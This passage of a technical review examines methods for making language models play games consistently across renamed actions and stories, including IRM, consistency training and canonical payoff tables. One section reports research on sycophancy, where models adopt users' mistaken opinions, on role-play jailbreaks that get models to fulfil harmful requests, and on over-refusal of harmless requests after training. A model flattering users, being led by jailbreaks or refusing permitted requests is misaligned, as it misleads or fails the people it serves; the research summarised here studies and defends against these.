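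Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that IRMv1 can fail where the exact two-level method succeeds. In the game example, suppose the payoff cue is right 90 per cent of the time, while the name is right 80 and 75 per cent of the time in the two training stories and 10 per cent in the test. The payoff cue is now the stronger one, and every method favors the action it indicates. When the name disagrees, exact IRM gives that action a probability of 90 per cent, ordinary training gives it 72 per cent, and the method that IRMv1 approximates gives it only 65 per cent. The test errors are 0.18, 0.28 and 0.38, respectively. A game-playing model that samples its actions would make more wrong moves the less confident it was in the payoff-favored action.

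The failure occurs because the slope condition is weaker than the original one. It requires only that one multiplier be best for all the predictions together, and a predictor can meet it by being too confident on some prompts and too cautious on others. Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't help. IRMv1's target moves to the correct solution only if the name is right between about 29 and 71 per cent of the time on average, so the data must already be roughly balanced.

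The method is also sensitive to small chance variations in the data. When Kamath and colleagues changed the cues' reliabilities by at most half a percentage point, as might happen in a finite sample, only a predictor that ignores both cues met the strict form of the slope condition. A moderate λ avoids this, but they know of no principled way to choose it. *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (Xiao and Madhyastha, 2021) also found that small changes can make IRMv1 generalize worse than ordinary training, and *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) attributes this fragility to the restriction on *w*.

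However, Kamath and colleagues confirmed that IRMv1 clearly beat ordinary training on the original Colored MNIST task. When they trained real networks on their own counterexample, the two methods did about equally well, so the failure was milder than the theory predicted.

### Well-tuned ordinary training is hard to beat

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven image collections, each divided into several environments. The study held out one environment at a time and gave every method the same networks and the same number of tuning attempts, for 45,900 trained networks in total. Ordinary training averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy in the held-out environments, and IRM averaged 66.0 per cent. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point.

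IRM's advantage over ordinary training on Colored MNIST depended on the method of choosing settings such as λ. Choosing them by accuracy on spare examples from the training environments gave 52.0 per cent for ordinary training and 51.8 for IRM, averaged over the three possible held-out environments. Using examples from the held-out environment itself gave 58.5 and 70.2. According to Kamath and colleagues, the original experiment also used the test environment to choose IRM's settings. IRM users normally have no examples from that environment. Someone who trains on games could write a validation set with balanced names, but could then train on balanced prompts instead of using IRM.

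Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz leave open whether ordinary training can be improved. In six of their seven collections, the environment probably changed only what the images looked like, not how they related to the answers, so these collections don't test the problem that IRM addresses. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute much of ordinary training's success to larger networks and to random alterations of the images, which they describe as "feature removal". Randomizing names and stories is the equivalent alteration for games.

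*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that minimizing the training error and a penalty together can raise the training error enough to hurt performance in both old and new environments. It proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the training error.

Recent results remain mixed. The one closest to games is a case study cited in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, where IRM brought little improvement over ordinary training in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *RMBRec* (2026), by contrast, three variants of IRM all substantially improved a system that recommends products. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) lists several newer methods that build on the IRMv1 penalty.

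### More direct methods

A trainer who can generate framings has other options, which differ mainly in what the trainer must know beforehand.

| Method | Needs known pairs of equivalent prompts? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | no, but needs each prompt's environment | many varied environments, and a λ that is hard to choose |
| Training on the worst story | no, but needs each prompt's story | faulty stories can dominate |
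| Penalty on paired framings | yes, with matching actions | answers to two prompts for each comparison |
| Copying answers from a clean prompt | yes, and the model must already play well on one of them | new answers to generate and check |
| Averaging over relabelings | yes, but a program can generate them | several answers for every decision |
| Translation into a standard table | no, once a reliable reader exists | an extra step that can misread the prompt |

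### Training on the worst story

Worst-group training gives more weight to the environments in which a model currently does worst. With games, the trainer should measure how far the model's payoff falls below that of the best action, because some games have lower payoffs than others. If a model plays badly in only one of 100 framings, its average reward barely drops, but worst-group training would concentrate on that framing.

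The method can't correct for a cue that misleads only outside the training set. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, it is equivalent to ordinary training with different weights on the environments. In the example with "share", the stories about friends are the harder of the two training sets. When the cues disagree in those stories, the payoff cue is right only 42.9 per cent of the time, so the best predictor still follows the name, and the model again gets 10 per cent right in the test. If "share" were instead right in 90 per cent of one set of stories and 10 per cent of the other, the method would weight the two sets equally, the name would no longer help predict the answer, and the model would learn to follow the payoffs.

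In the comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, worst-group training averaged 65.5 per cent, slightly below IRM. Worst-group training also has a weakness with written stories, because if a story misstates a payoff, the model keeps losing points in it and the method gives that story more and more weight.

### Penalizing different choices in paired framings

If *x* and *x*′ are two framings of the same game, the trainer can maximize

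*J*(π) − μ × average of *D*(π(· | *x*), π(· | *x*′)).

*J* is the average reward, μ is the weight of the penalty, and *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence used in the robustness score. The divergence has to compare the underlying actions, not the names in the answers.

Neither GRPO's advantages nor the KL penalty compares a model's answers across prompts, but this term does. It can therefore remove the difference that the KL penalty otherwise preserves. Take LLaMa-2's starting log-odds of defecting, 3.38 in the business story and −2.35 in the friend story, and let μ be so large that the model must defect equally often in both. Setting the derivative of the reward minus the two KL penalties to zero gives

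log-odds of defecting = average of the two starting log-odds + Δ/β.

The average is 0.515, and Δ/β is 1 under the strong penalty from the earlier example. The results are below.

| | Business story | Friend story |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and strong KL penalty | 98.8% | 20.6% |
| The same, with forced consistency | 82.0% | 82.0% |

The consistency term pulls the two stories toward a compromise, so play improves a great deal in the friend story but gets worse in the business story. With the weak KL penalty, the model would defect almost always in both stories even without the term, so adding it would hardly matter. When the two actions have the same payoff, reward favors neither, but the term would still make the model defect at the same rate in both stories, 62.6 per cent of the time, instead of at two different rates.

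The divergence is harder to measure when the model reasons before it acts, because the trainer must estimate action probabilities from samples. With eight answers per framing, an estimate near one half has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so even a perfectly consistent model would appear to vary across framings.

Comparing the answers word by word avoids the need for many samples. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) adds a KL penalty between the model's outputs on the original and altered prompts during reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. It presents the penalty as a practical substitute and leaves open whether reducing word-level differences makes the final answers agree. The method would need to change for a renamed game, because the correct answers to the two prompts use different words.

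Contrastive training works on a model's internal representations. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, CoIN, which draws together the representations of prompts with the same meaning and separates those of prompts that look alike but mean different things. With games, the trainer would draw together the business and friend versions of the same payoff table and separate two friend stories with different payoffs. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that Aissi and colleagues, who found that models group prompts by wording, used a contrastive loss in reinforcement learning.

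### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

Consistency training can also use a model's answer to one prompt as the target for another. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on sycophancy and jailbreaks in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). A sycophantic model adopts a user's mistaken opinion. A jailbreak uses extra text, such as a role-playing story, to get a model to fulfill a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse.

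They added an opinion or a jailbreak to a clean prompt to make a wrapped version. In bias-augmented consistency training, they trained the model to give the wrapped prompt the same answer it had given the clean one. Their own variant, activation consistency training, instead brought the model's internal activations on the wrapped prompt close to those on the clean prompt, over the text that both prompts share at the end.

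Both variants reduced sycophancy about equally well, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Training on answers worked better against jailbreaks, reducing the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent on one benchmark. But it also made the model answer substantially fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. Averaged over two benchmarks of each kind, attacks succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time after training on answers, and the model answered 75.5 per cent of the harmless requests. After training on activations, the figures were 38.1 and 88.3 per cent. Irpan and colleagues suggest that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would reduce this side effect.

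In a smaller model, training on answers moved the activations for the two versions of a prompt further apart. A model can therefore learn to give the same answer to both versions without processing them in the same way, so consistent play on training pairs doesn't show that the model has learned to ignore the wording in general.

To use this method on games, a trainer would need a clean prompt, but it isn't obvious what that would be, because a game needs names for its actions. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), which introduced the method, notes the same problem with multiple-choice questions, which have to list their answers in some order. A bare payoff table at least removes the story, and the model could then learn to give the same answer, with translated names, when the story is present. The method may also help with unfamiliar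 framings, since training against one kind of bias in the 2024 paper also reduced eight others.

The method copies mistakes as readily as good answers. Irpan and colleagues warn that it can make a model consistently unsafe, and they kept only training examples in which the model had behaved well on the clean prompt. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) warns of the same danger. In a game, the payoffs show which action is better, so a trainer can discard bad answers or reduce the need for copying by rewarding the right action directly. Irpan and colleagues also worry that a model trained this way may ignore too much of the prompt, which would be a serious fault if the wording carried information about the other player.

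*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to attention weights and to the activations inside each layer. It also extends the tests to attacks that give the model a harmful persona or write the start of its answer for it. Both new versions performed competitively with the older ones.

### Averaging over relabelings

A model can also become invariant to names without further training. A program asks the model about all four relabelings of a two-by-two game's actions, translates the answers and averages the probabilities:

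π̄(*a* | *g*) = ¼ Σ π(ℓ(*a*) | ℓ(*g*)),

where the sum runs over the four relabelings ℓ. Swapping the names in the original prompt only changes the order of the four terms, so the average stays the same.

Suppose a model chooses the best action with probability 0.95 when the action is named "A" and 0.60 when it is named "B". Averaging over the two names gives 0.775 whichever name the action has, so the letter no longer affects the result, but the model still chooses wrongly in more than a fifth of games. Taking the most likely answer to each version and then a majority vote would give the best action every time, because that action is more likely under both names.

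Averaging over every relabeling requires four answers per decision, or 36 when each player has three actions, although a random selection of relabelings would require fewer. The guarantee covers only the names included in the average. No one can list every possible story to average over, so the result can still change when a user tells a new one.

A trainer can avoid repeating this computation by teaching the model to reproduce the combined answer. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) uses the majority answer across several wordings of a prompt as the training target. On 11 datasets, this raised both agreement between wordings and average accuracy scores, and the gains extended to prompt formats left out of training. But the majority answer can be wrong, so the payoffs are again a better guide. If a model cooperates in three out of five versions of a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, training on the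 majority answer teaches it to cooperate in all five.

### Translating the prompt into a standard table

The most thorough approach keeps the prompt's wording away from the part of the system that chooses an action. A language model or other parser first extracts the payoff table from the prompt. For a two-by-two game, a program then generates the eight tables that can be made by relabeling the actions and swapping the players, and keeps the one that comes first in a fixed order. Every version of the game therefore produces the same standard table. A second model or an ordinary solver picks an action from that table, and the program translates it back into the user's words. If two actions are interchangeable, the program has to choose between them at random.

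The choice can depend on names, order or story only when the reader gets the payoff table wrong. If it misreads 2 per cent of business stories and 15 per cent of stories about friends, play will differ between the two, even with a perfect solver. The trainer can measure these errors directly, because every generated prompt comes with its true payoff table, and the reader can learn from single prompts without pairs.

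The approach suits prompts that state their payoffs. A message about a quarrel with a neighbor rarely does, so the model would have to guess the payoffs, and the story would influence its choice by influencing that guess.

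## Has training on relabeled games made language models invariant?

Experiments so far do not show that training on games makes a language model play the same way when a game's names and story change. The best evidence comes from bare payoff tables, where trained models handle swapped rows and columns fairly well. Other studies vary the prompts during training or test the trained model on different tasks, but they don't compare its choices across several wordings of the same game.

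Three tests measure different kinds of invariance. The first only reorders the rows and columns of a payoff table. The second gives the actions new names or swaps the old ones. The third, and hardest, puts the payoffs into a story that the model did not meet in training. A model can pass one test and fail another. Even within the second test, the models that Tennant and colleagues trained coped with new names but not with swapped ones.

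### Practice on anonymous tables

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* comes closest to a clean experiment on reordered tables. It trained Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Every training step used a new 2×2 or 3×3 table of whole numbers between −9 and 9. The prompt contained no action names or story, and the model had to state how often each player should choose each row or column.

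The numbers in each table were drawn independently from the same range, so every reordering of a table was as likely to appear as the table itself. No position was better on average, so favoring the first row would have given no advantage. The training therefore randomized positions without a separate step.

Before training, the model solved every textbook game presented under its usual name. On anonymous tables, it solved 34 per cent of 2×2 games, 18 per cent of 3×3 games and 2 per cent of 5×5 games. Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced its success on 2×2 games from 34 to 10 per cent. The model had apparently learned the answers to famous games rather than how to work them out.

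The experiment scored answers by exploitability, which measures how much the players could gain by departing from the proposed strategies. Let *A* be the table of the row player's payoffs, and let *p* and *q* be the proposed probabilities for the rows and columns. The exploitability is

*E* = maxᵢ (*Aq*)ᵢ − minⱼ (*pA*)ⱼ.

The first term is the most that the row player could earn against *q*. The second is the least that the row player could end up with if the column player knew *p*. The two are equal exactly when the strategies form an equilibrium, so *E* is then zero. The reward is

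*r* = 1 − *E* / (2 × (highest payoff − lowest payoff)).

In Matching Pennies with a stake of 1, the row player wins if the coins match. Suppose the model proposes that the row player choose heads 60 per cent of the time and the column player 50 per cent. The row player can't gain by changing this mixture, because heads and tails both earn 0 on average against an even mixture. But a column player who knew the row player's mixture would always play tails, and the row player would lose 0.2 per game on average. So *E* is 0.2 and the reward is 1 − 0.2/4 = 0.95. A reward above 0.90 counted as a success, so this answer would pass even though the right mixture is half and half. At 80 per cent heads, the reward would be 0.85 and the answer would fail.

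A program can compute this reward from the payoff table alone, without knowing the equilibrium. The reward-trained models learned from it through GRPO, with eight answers per game. The supervised models learned to copy equilibria a solver had calculated. Each method ran three times, changing only the random seed. The results table gives average success in per cent. The maximin rule, which needs no training, picks the action whose worst payoff is highest.

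| | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, best of four answers | 34 | 18 | 2 |
| Supervised training, best of four | 100 | 97 | 61 |
| Supervised training, first answer | 100 | 84 | 33 |
| Reward training, best of four | 85 | 66 | 37 |
| Reward training, first answer | 77 | 50 | 21 |
| Maximin rule | 72 | 74 | 28 |

Best-of-four scoring counts a game as solved if any of four answers succeeds, so a model that solves a table one time in six would pass about half the time. Because a real player gets only one move, first answers are a better guide to actual play, and these also improved greatly with training. No model had seen a 5×5 table before the test, so the gains there must come from something more general than memorized tables.

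Reward training was much less reliable than supervised training. Three reward-training runs with different random seeds solved 58, 40 and 14 per cent of the 5×5 games, so the worst run did half as well as the maximin rule. Even on 3×3 tables, a size used in training, the average for reward training was below the rule's. Single runs can also be misleading. On 8×8 tables with payoffs from a bell-shaped distribution, one reward-trained model solved 83 per cent of games and one supervised model solved 50 per cent, but over three seeds reward training averaged 36 per cent and supervised training 49 per cent.

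### What the permutation errors measure

To test for invariance, *Equilibrium Residuals* reordered the rows and columns of tables at random and compared the rewards before and after. The mean difference was between 0.019 and 0.054. Adding a constant to the payoffs or multiplying them by a positive number changed the reward by 0.029 to 0.044.

These differences are larger than they look on a scale from 0 to 1. *E* never exceeds the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs, so any readable answer earns at least 0.5. A difference of 0.054 is about a tenth of the remaining range, and more than half of the 0.10 that an answer can lose before it counts as a failure. The study gives no figure for the untrained model, so it is also unclear how much training helped.

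Equal rewards do not guarantee equal play, either. Suppose a model always gives the first row of Matching Pennies a probability of 60 per cent. It plays heads 60 per cent of the time when heads is the first row, and 40 per cent when the rows are swapped. The reward is 0.95 in both cases, so the measured difference is zero, even though the model is choosing by position. Mixing evenly in every game would also give a difference of zero, but the trained models clearly do more than that, because that strategy solves only 4 per cent of 5×5 games. A proper test of invariance would match up the corresponding rows and columns and compare their probabilities, as the robustness score does.

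Training a model to copy a solver can teach it to depend on the order of the rows. Some tables have several equilibria, and a solver that breaks ties by position will choose a different underlying action when the rows are reordered. The exploitability reward avoids this by treating all equilibria of a table alike. Tables with several equilibria should be uncommon among random ones, but they would matter more in supervised training on coordination games.

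In a further experiment, *Equilibrium Residuals* hid 3×3 games inside larger tables by adding rows and columns that no sensible player would use, which leaves the equilibrium unchanged. On tables padded this way to 12×12, the supervised models solved 95 per cent of games on average, and the one reward-trained model tested solved 90 per cent. When the added rows and columns contained random numbers instead, one supervised model solved 6 per cent and one reward-trained model solved 2 per cent.

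The contrast suggests that the trained models can tell which actions are worth considering. But if the original game was always in the top-left corner, a simpler explanation is that the models played only the first three rows and columns. They would then succeed on the first kind of table and fail on the second, where the added actions matter. Shuffling the rows and columns of the padded tables would help show which explanation is right.

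The trained models therefore nearly pass the test with reordered tables. The study did not include the other two tests, because its games had neither action names nor stories. Its games were also zero-sum, so the players could never do better by cooperating. The friend story had its largest effect on GPT-4 in games where cooperation helps both players, and training on zero-sum tables doesn't teach a model to ignore the story in those games.

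### Varied templates, and a faulty transformation

*GIFT* trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on nine matrix games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken. It varied the wording by presenting the games through several prompt templates. To stop the models from memorizing numbers, the training program also multiplied each payoff table by −1 or left it unchanged, and shifted all its payoffs up or down by 100.

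After training on matrix games alone, the smaller model chose an equilibrium action 44 per cent of the time, up from 7 per cent, and the larger model did so 64 per cent of the time, up from 40 per cent. The larger model's average score on four tests of general knowledge, writing and social reasoning also rose slightly, from 53.4 to 55.0 per cent.

*GIFT* states that its transformations preserve the games' equilibria. Adding 100 to the payoffs does preserve them, but multiplying the payoffs by −1 does not always. The table shows the paper's Stag Hunt before and after multiplying the payoffs by −1 and adding 100.

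| | Player 2 chooses 1 | Player 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses 1** | 3, 3 → 97, 97 | 0, 1 → 100, 99 |
| **Player 1 chooses 2** | 1, 0 → 99, 100 | 1, 1 → 99, 99 |

In the original game, as in any Stag Hunt, the players choose the same action in both pure equilibria. After the change, if the opponent chooses 1, a player gets 97 by also choosing 1 and 99 by choosing 2. If the opponent chooses 2, the player gets 99 by also choosing 2 and 100 by choosing 1. Each player now does better by choosing the opposite of the other's action, as in Chicken, so the players choose different actions in both pure equilibria. The only original equilibrium that remains is the one in which both players randomize, because two actions with equal expected payoffs remain equal when both payoffs change sign.

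The same operation changes the dominant action in the Prisoner's Dilemma from action 2 to action 1. After the change, action 1 earns 97 when action 2 would earn 95, and 100 when action 2 would earn 99.

Whether this harmed the training depends on how the program determined which answers to reward. If it recalculated the equilibria for each new table, the rewards were correct, and the change of sign usefully moved the better action from one position to the other. If it kept the original equilibria as the right answers, it rewarded the dominated action in about half of the Prisoner's Dilemma prompts. The original answers would still be right if the prompt described the numbers as costs to keep low, since a negative cost is a gain, but the example template in *GIFT* calls them payoffs. *GIFT* does not make clear which method the program used, but its claim that the equilibria stay the same is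 a reason to worry that the program kept the original ones.

If the program checked only the model's own action, the change of sign would affect the Stag Hunt less than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both of the Stag Hunt's actions belong to some equilibrium before and after the change, so either answer would pass.

Even with correct rewards, the results would not show what effect the varied templates had. *GIFT* did not train a comparison model with one template and unchanged numbers, so the gains may come entirely from practice on the nine games. It also did not report how often a model changes its choice when the same table appears in a different template. Although it randomized part of the framing, it provides no result on any of the three tests of invariance.

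### Teaching preferences from worked examples

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used supervised training to give GPT-4o a consistent aim. They made two versions, each trained on 400 worked examples. The "rational" version maximizes its own expected payoff. The "moral" version gives equal weight to that payoff and to what it would earn if the other player acted as it does.

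All the training examples came from one game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. The actions had neutral names such as "LEFT" and "WEST", and each example had different payoffs and a step-by-step calculation of the best choice. Lu and colleagues then tested the models on this game and two others. In the Trust Game, one player can invest money with another, who may return part of the proceeds or keep everything. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get very little if the other refuses.

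The table compares the two models with a player who cares only about the stated payoffs. Figures are percentages of runs.

| | GPT-4o | Rational version | Payoff-maximizing player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after the other player has cooperated | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns money in the Trust Game | 95 | 55 | 0 |
| Accepts 15 points when refusing leaves 10 | 54 | 0 | 100 |

Training worked as intended for the second mover in the practiced game. In the Trust Game it had only about half the intended effect, and the rational version refused every offer of 15 points, which the original model had accepted more than half the time. The model learned to follow the payoffs in one position of one game, but not in general. This test changes the rules as well as the words, so wording alone can't explain the failures.

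The rational version also went wrong when it moved first in the practiced game, cooperating every time. With payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, it estimated that the other player would cooperate 50 per cent of the time after cooperation and 47 per cent after defection. Given those estimates, cooperating would earn 27.5 points on average and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that their choice of examples may have caused the error. To set the rational player apart from other types, they had favored payoff tables that the types would play differently, and in many of these a rational first mover should cooperate. The model seems to have learned the common answer instead of the calculation. A trainer who filters games should therefore check that each action is still the better one about equally often.

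Two later tests examine the effect of wording more directly. In a repeated pricing game, two sellers faced the same demand under two sets of instructions. One set stressed protecting long-run profit, while the other encouraged exploration and pointed out that undercutting a rival sells more. The original GPT-4o changed its prices most between the two sets of instructions, and the moral version changed them least.

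That looks like progress toward invariance, but the evidence is limited. Each pairing had only three runs of 300 rounds, and the instructions gave different advice, so a sensible seller might respond to them. The moral version was also slow to change its price once it had settled on one, which would make it look insensitive to wording. Under the competitive instructions, it often charged less than the equilibrium price of 1.47.

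The other test asked how willing the models would be to buy a self-driving car that saves the most lives, even at its passengers' expense. On a scale of 0 to 100, the rational version averaged 20 when its fellow passenger was a family member and 87.5 when the passenger was a coworker. The moral version averaged 66 and 67, and the original model 66 and 71. Similar training on neutrally worded games therefore made the rational version far more responsive to the relationship and the moral version slightly less so. The question states no payoffs, and a buyer may reasonably care more about a relative's life, so neither response is a mistake. But the result shows that neutral names in training don't by themselves make a model indifferent to relationship words later.

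### From number games to other tasks

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the games on which Tennant and colleagues tested their models were too similar to the training games to prove that the models had generalized. Tests on very different tasks avoid this objection.

*Pedagogical Games*, a workshop paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, trained a model on purely numerical games with moral rewards and no moral language. The trained model took up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in interactive environments with unrelated subject matter. This happened only after training on repeated public goods games, in which a group of players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund, and not after training on pairwise games of reciprocity. The complexity of the training environment also had to match the model's ability.

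This is good evidence that training on numbers can change behavior in settings described in words. However, 35 per cent is the largest reduction, not the average, and the rewards taught the model to cooperate rather than to maximize its own payoff. A model could become less harmful in every setting and still cooperate more with friends than with business partners. The failure of the pairwise games is a reason for caution about framing randomization, which is still mainly a proposal for two-player games. Such games may be too simple to teach a habit that carries over to other settings, however many different stories are used to present them.

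Self-play, in which a model learns by playing against itself, has produced gains on games left out of training. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on Tic-Tac-Toe, the very small poker game Kuhn Poker, and a reduced version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. They tested it on Connect Four, the larger poker game Leduc Hold'em, and a harder version of Hanabi. A model trained on all three games improved by 28.7 per cent on Leduc Hold'em and 22.9 per cent on the harder Hanabi.

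In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and a simple negotiation game. They also report better play in games outside the training set. One model's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent, although its training included no such problems.

Both studies show that skills learned in games can carry over, which gives some hope that a model will learn to compare payoffs and not just memorize answers. But the experiments tested only whether models play better in a harder game, not whether they play equally well when a familiar game is reworded. Although Leduc Hold'em has new rules, it is still poker, so a model can use what it knows about betting and bluffing. The same model might play worse if Kuhn Poker were rewritten as a story about two firms bidding for a contract.

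Trainers who randomize seats in a zero-sum game can lose the training signal if they score one answer from both sides. If the answer earns *r* for the row player, it earns −*r* for the column player. When GRPO puts both rewards in one group, their average is zero and the two advantages are *r*/σ and −*r*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation. Both advantages apply to the same text, so they cancel exactly and the model learns nothing from the game, as *Equilibrium Residuals* proves. The self-play studies *MARSHAL* and *SPIRAL* instead let each player write its own answers and compare them with a separate baseline for each role. In *SPIRAL*, models trained without separate baselines gradually stopped writing out any reasoning after about 200 steps.

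### The missing comparison

A direct test of framing randomization would train copies of one model on differently worded sets of the same games, then evaluate them all on the same held-out stories. A brief search of papers since June 2025 found no such experiment, though a wider search might find one. The table describes the versions this test would need, all with the same number of prompts and new payoffs in every prompt.

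| Version | Action names | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording | one pair, never swapped | one |
| Random names | drawn for each prompt | one |
| Random stories | one pair, never swapped | many, drawn independently of the payoffs |
| Random names and stories | drawn for each prompt | many, drawn independently of the payoffs |
| Matched stories | drawn for each prompt | many, each always with the same type of game |

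The essential control is a model trained with fixed wording. If the better action changes from prompt to prompt, this model also has to read the payoffs to earn a high reward, and that practice alone may be enough for it to do quite well in a new story. To show that varied wording helps, a model trained with it would have to outperform this control.

The matched version has as many stories as the fully random one, but each story reveals the type of game. If it did as well on held-out stories, the number of stories would matter more than their independence from the payoffs. If it did much worse, that would confirm that collecting realistic scenarios without balancing them is dangerous.

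The study should then test each version and the untrained model on reordered tables, new names and held-out stories with identical payoffs. For every pair of framings, it should report the difference in how often the model takes each underlying action, as well as how often it takes the better one. The games should include some where cooperation helps both players.

The starting model's play must also vary with the story, or the training will have nothing to fix. Lu and colleagues found that two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Trust Game, even without special training. If a model already plays by the payoffs in every story, all five versions will look equally good. A pilot test should therefore rule this out before anyone pays for the training.

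The comparison could require many training runs, because the results of reward training vary so much between seeds. If success rates have a standard deviation *s* across seeds and each version has *n* seeds, the standard error of the difference between two versions is *s* × √(2/*n*). In *Equilibrium Residuals*, *s* was about 22 points on 5×5 tables. With three seeds per version, the standard error would be 18 points, enough to hide a substantial benefit. Each version would need about 39 seeds for a difference of 10 points to be twice its standard error. On 2×2 tables, where *s* was 12 points, each version would need 12 seeds, or 60 training runs for the five versions.

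## What does a player lose by ignoring labels that others use?

A model that ignored every label would score worse in games where the other players rely on labels. People who can't talk to each other often coordinate on the option with the most prominent name, and a friendly story can be a good reason to expect a cooperative partner. How much the model loses depends on the game and on whether the other players ignore labels too.

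### Interchangeable options

Suppose two players each pick one of *n* options and win a point if they pick the same one. The options differ only in their names, which the prompt lists in alphabetical order. The first section showed that a payoff-invariant player must choose evenly between two such options, because swapping their names leaves the prompt unchanged. With more options, the same argument applies to every pair, so the player must pick each option with probability 1/*n*.

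If two such players choose independently, they both pick a given option with probability 1/*n*². There are *n* options, so they match with probability *n* × 1/*n*² = 1/*n*, which is half the time with two options and a tenth of the time with ten.

No other policy does worse when both players use it. Suppose each player picks option *i* with probability 1/*n* + *d*ᵢ, where the deviations *d*ᵢ add up to zero. The players then match with probability

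Σ (1/*n* + *d*ᵢ)² = 1/*n* + Σ *d*ᵢ²,

which is above 1/*n* unless every deviation is zero. Any shared leaning toward one name helps, however arbitrary it is. With two options, players who both choose "A" 90 per cent of the time match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of games.

A player loses by ignoring the names only when the partner has a predictable favorite. If the partner picks evenly among the *n* options, every choice matches 1/*n* of the time, whether or not the player uses the names.

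### How people use names

Thomas Schelling, the economist who introduced focal points, asked where two friends who have lost each other in New York should go. The payoffs favor no street corner, but some places come to mind before others. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) studied such choices experimentally in *The Nature of Salience*. In a companion experiment, *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games* (1994), they used games whose equilibria differed only in their labels to test whether players draw on shared ideas of what stands out. Later experiments have confirmed that prominent labels help people coordinate when the payoffs are equal.

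Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, measured both how strong such labels are and how easily they fail. In one game, two players tried to meet at either the Sears Tower or a less famous Chicago skyscraper. When meeting at either building paid each player $100, 90 per cent of 60 participants chose the Sears Tower, so two participants picked at random would meet 82 per cent of the time. A player who ignored the names, and so chose at random, would meet a random participant only half the time, while one who chose the Sears Tower would do so 90 per cent of the time.

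In another version, a meeting was worth $100 to one player and $101 to the other. Only 60 per cent of 99 participants chose the Sears Tower. If both roles chose it at that rate, pairs would meet 52 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. The benefit of using the name would shrink from 40 percentage points to 10. Crawford and colleagues asked participants to imagine playing this game with a student from the University of Chicago, so their answers may differ from what people would do for real money.

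In *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, raising the stakes made people more likely to coordinate on the prominent label when the payoffs were symmetric, but made no difference when they were asymmetric. Labels therefore matter most in games where a player that ignores them has no other basis for choosing.

Michael Bacharach's theory explains focal points by the descriptions that players notice. A player can act only on a description that has occurred to her, such as "a block", "a red block" or "the block with the odd grain". Suppose two players choose from ten wooden blocks, two red and eight blue, and one of the blue blocks has an odd grain. Everyone notices the colors, but each player notices the grain only with probability *v*. If both players pick a red block at random, they match half the time. If each picks the odd block when she notices it and a red block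 otherwise, they match with probability

*v*² + ½(1 − *v*)².

The first term covers the case where both notice the grain, and the second covers the case where neither does. The total is above one half only if *v* is above 2/3. A unique feature is therefore a good focal point only if people are likely to notice it. A payoff-invariant player can in effect describe each object only as "a block", so two such players match one time in ten.

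### Do language models find focal points?

Cobben and colleagues tested this on the 180 coordination scenarios in their benchmark, with the payoffs stated in numbers. Two copies of the same model reached the best outcome in about 85 per cent of games, compared with 50 per cent for random choice. But models often picked whichever option came first, which helps only if both players see the same order. When the order changed, models lost 10.5 percentage points on average, about 30 per cent of their advantage over chance. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from late 2025, lost only 3 to 6 points, which suggests that they relied more on what the options meant.

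Training these models to ignore both order and meaning would reduce their coordination rate to 50 per cent wherever the options are interchangeable. Removing only the preference for the first option would reduce it much less, and would be an improvement if the other player might see a different order.

The models matched less often when the players' interests differed. In Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to match but each prefers a different option, the models matched in 47 per cent of the prose scenarios, compared with an average of 80 per cent for the prose coordination scenarios. This resembles the drop that Crawford and colleagues found in people, although the two sets of scenarios also differ in other ways.

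Playing against a copy makes coordination look easier than it is. Across the benchmark, pairs of different models reached the socially best outcome 6 points less often than pairs of copies. A convention that works between copies of one model may fail with a partner that has learned a different convention.

### Training for an unfamiliar partner

Self-play can teach an agent conventions that nobody else knows. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 point for a match and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers. Another agent, trained separately, may settle on a different one, so the two match a ninth of the time and score 0.11 on average.

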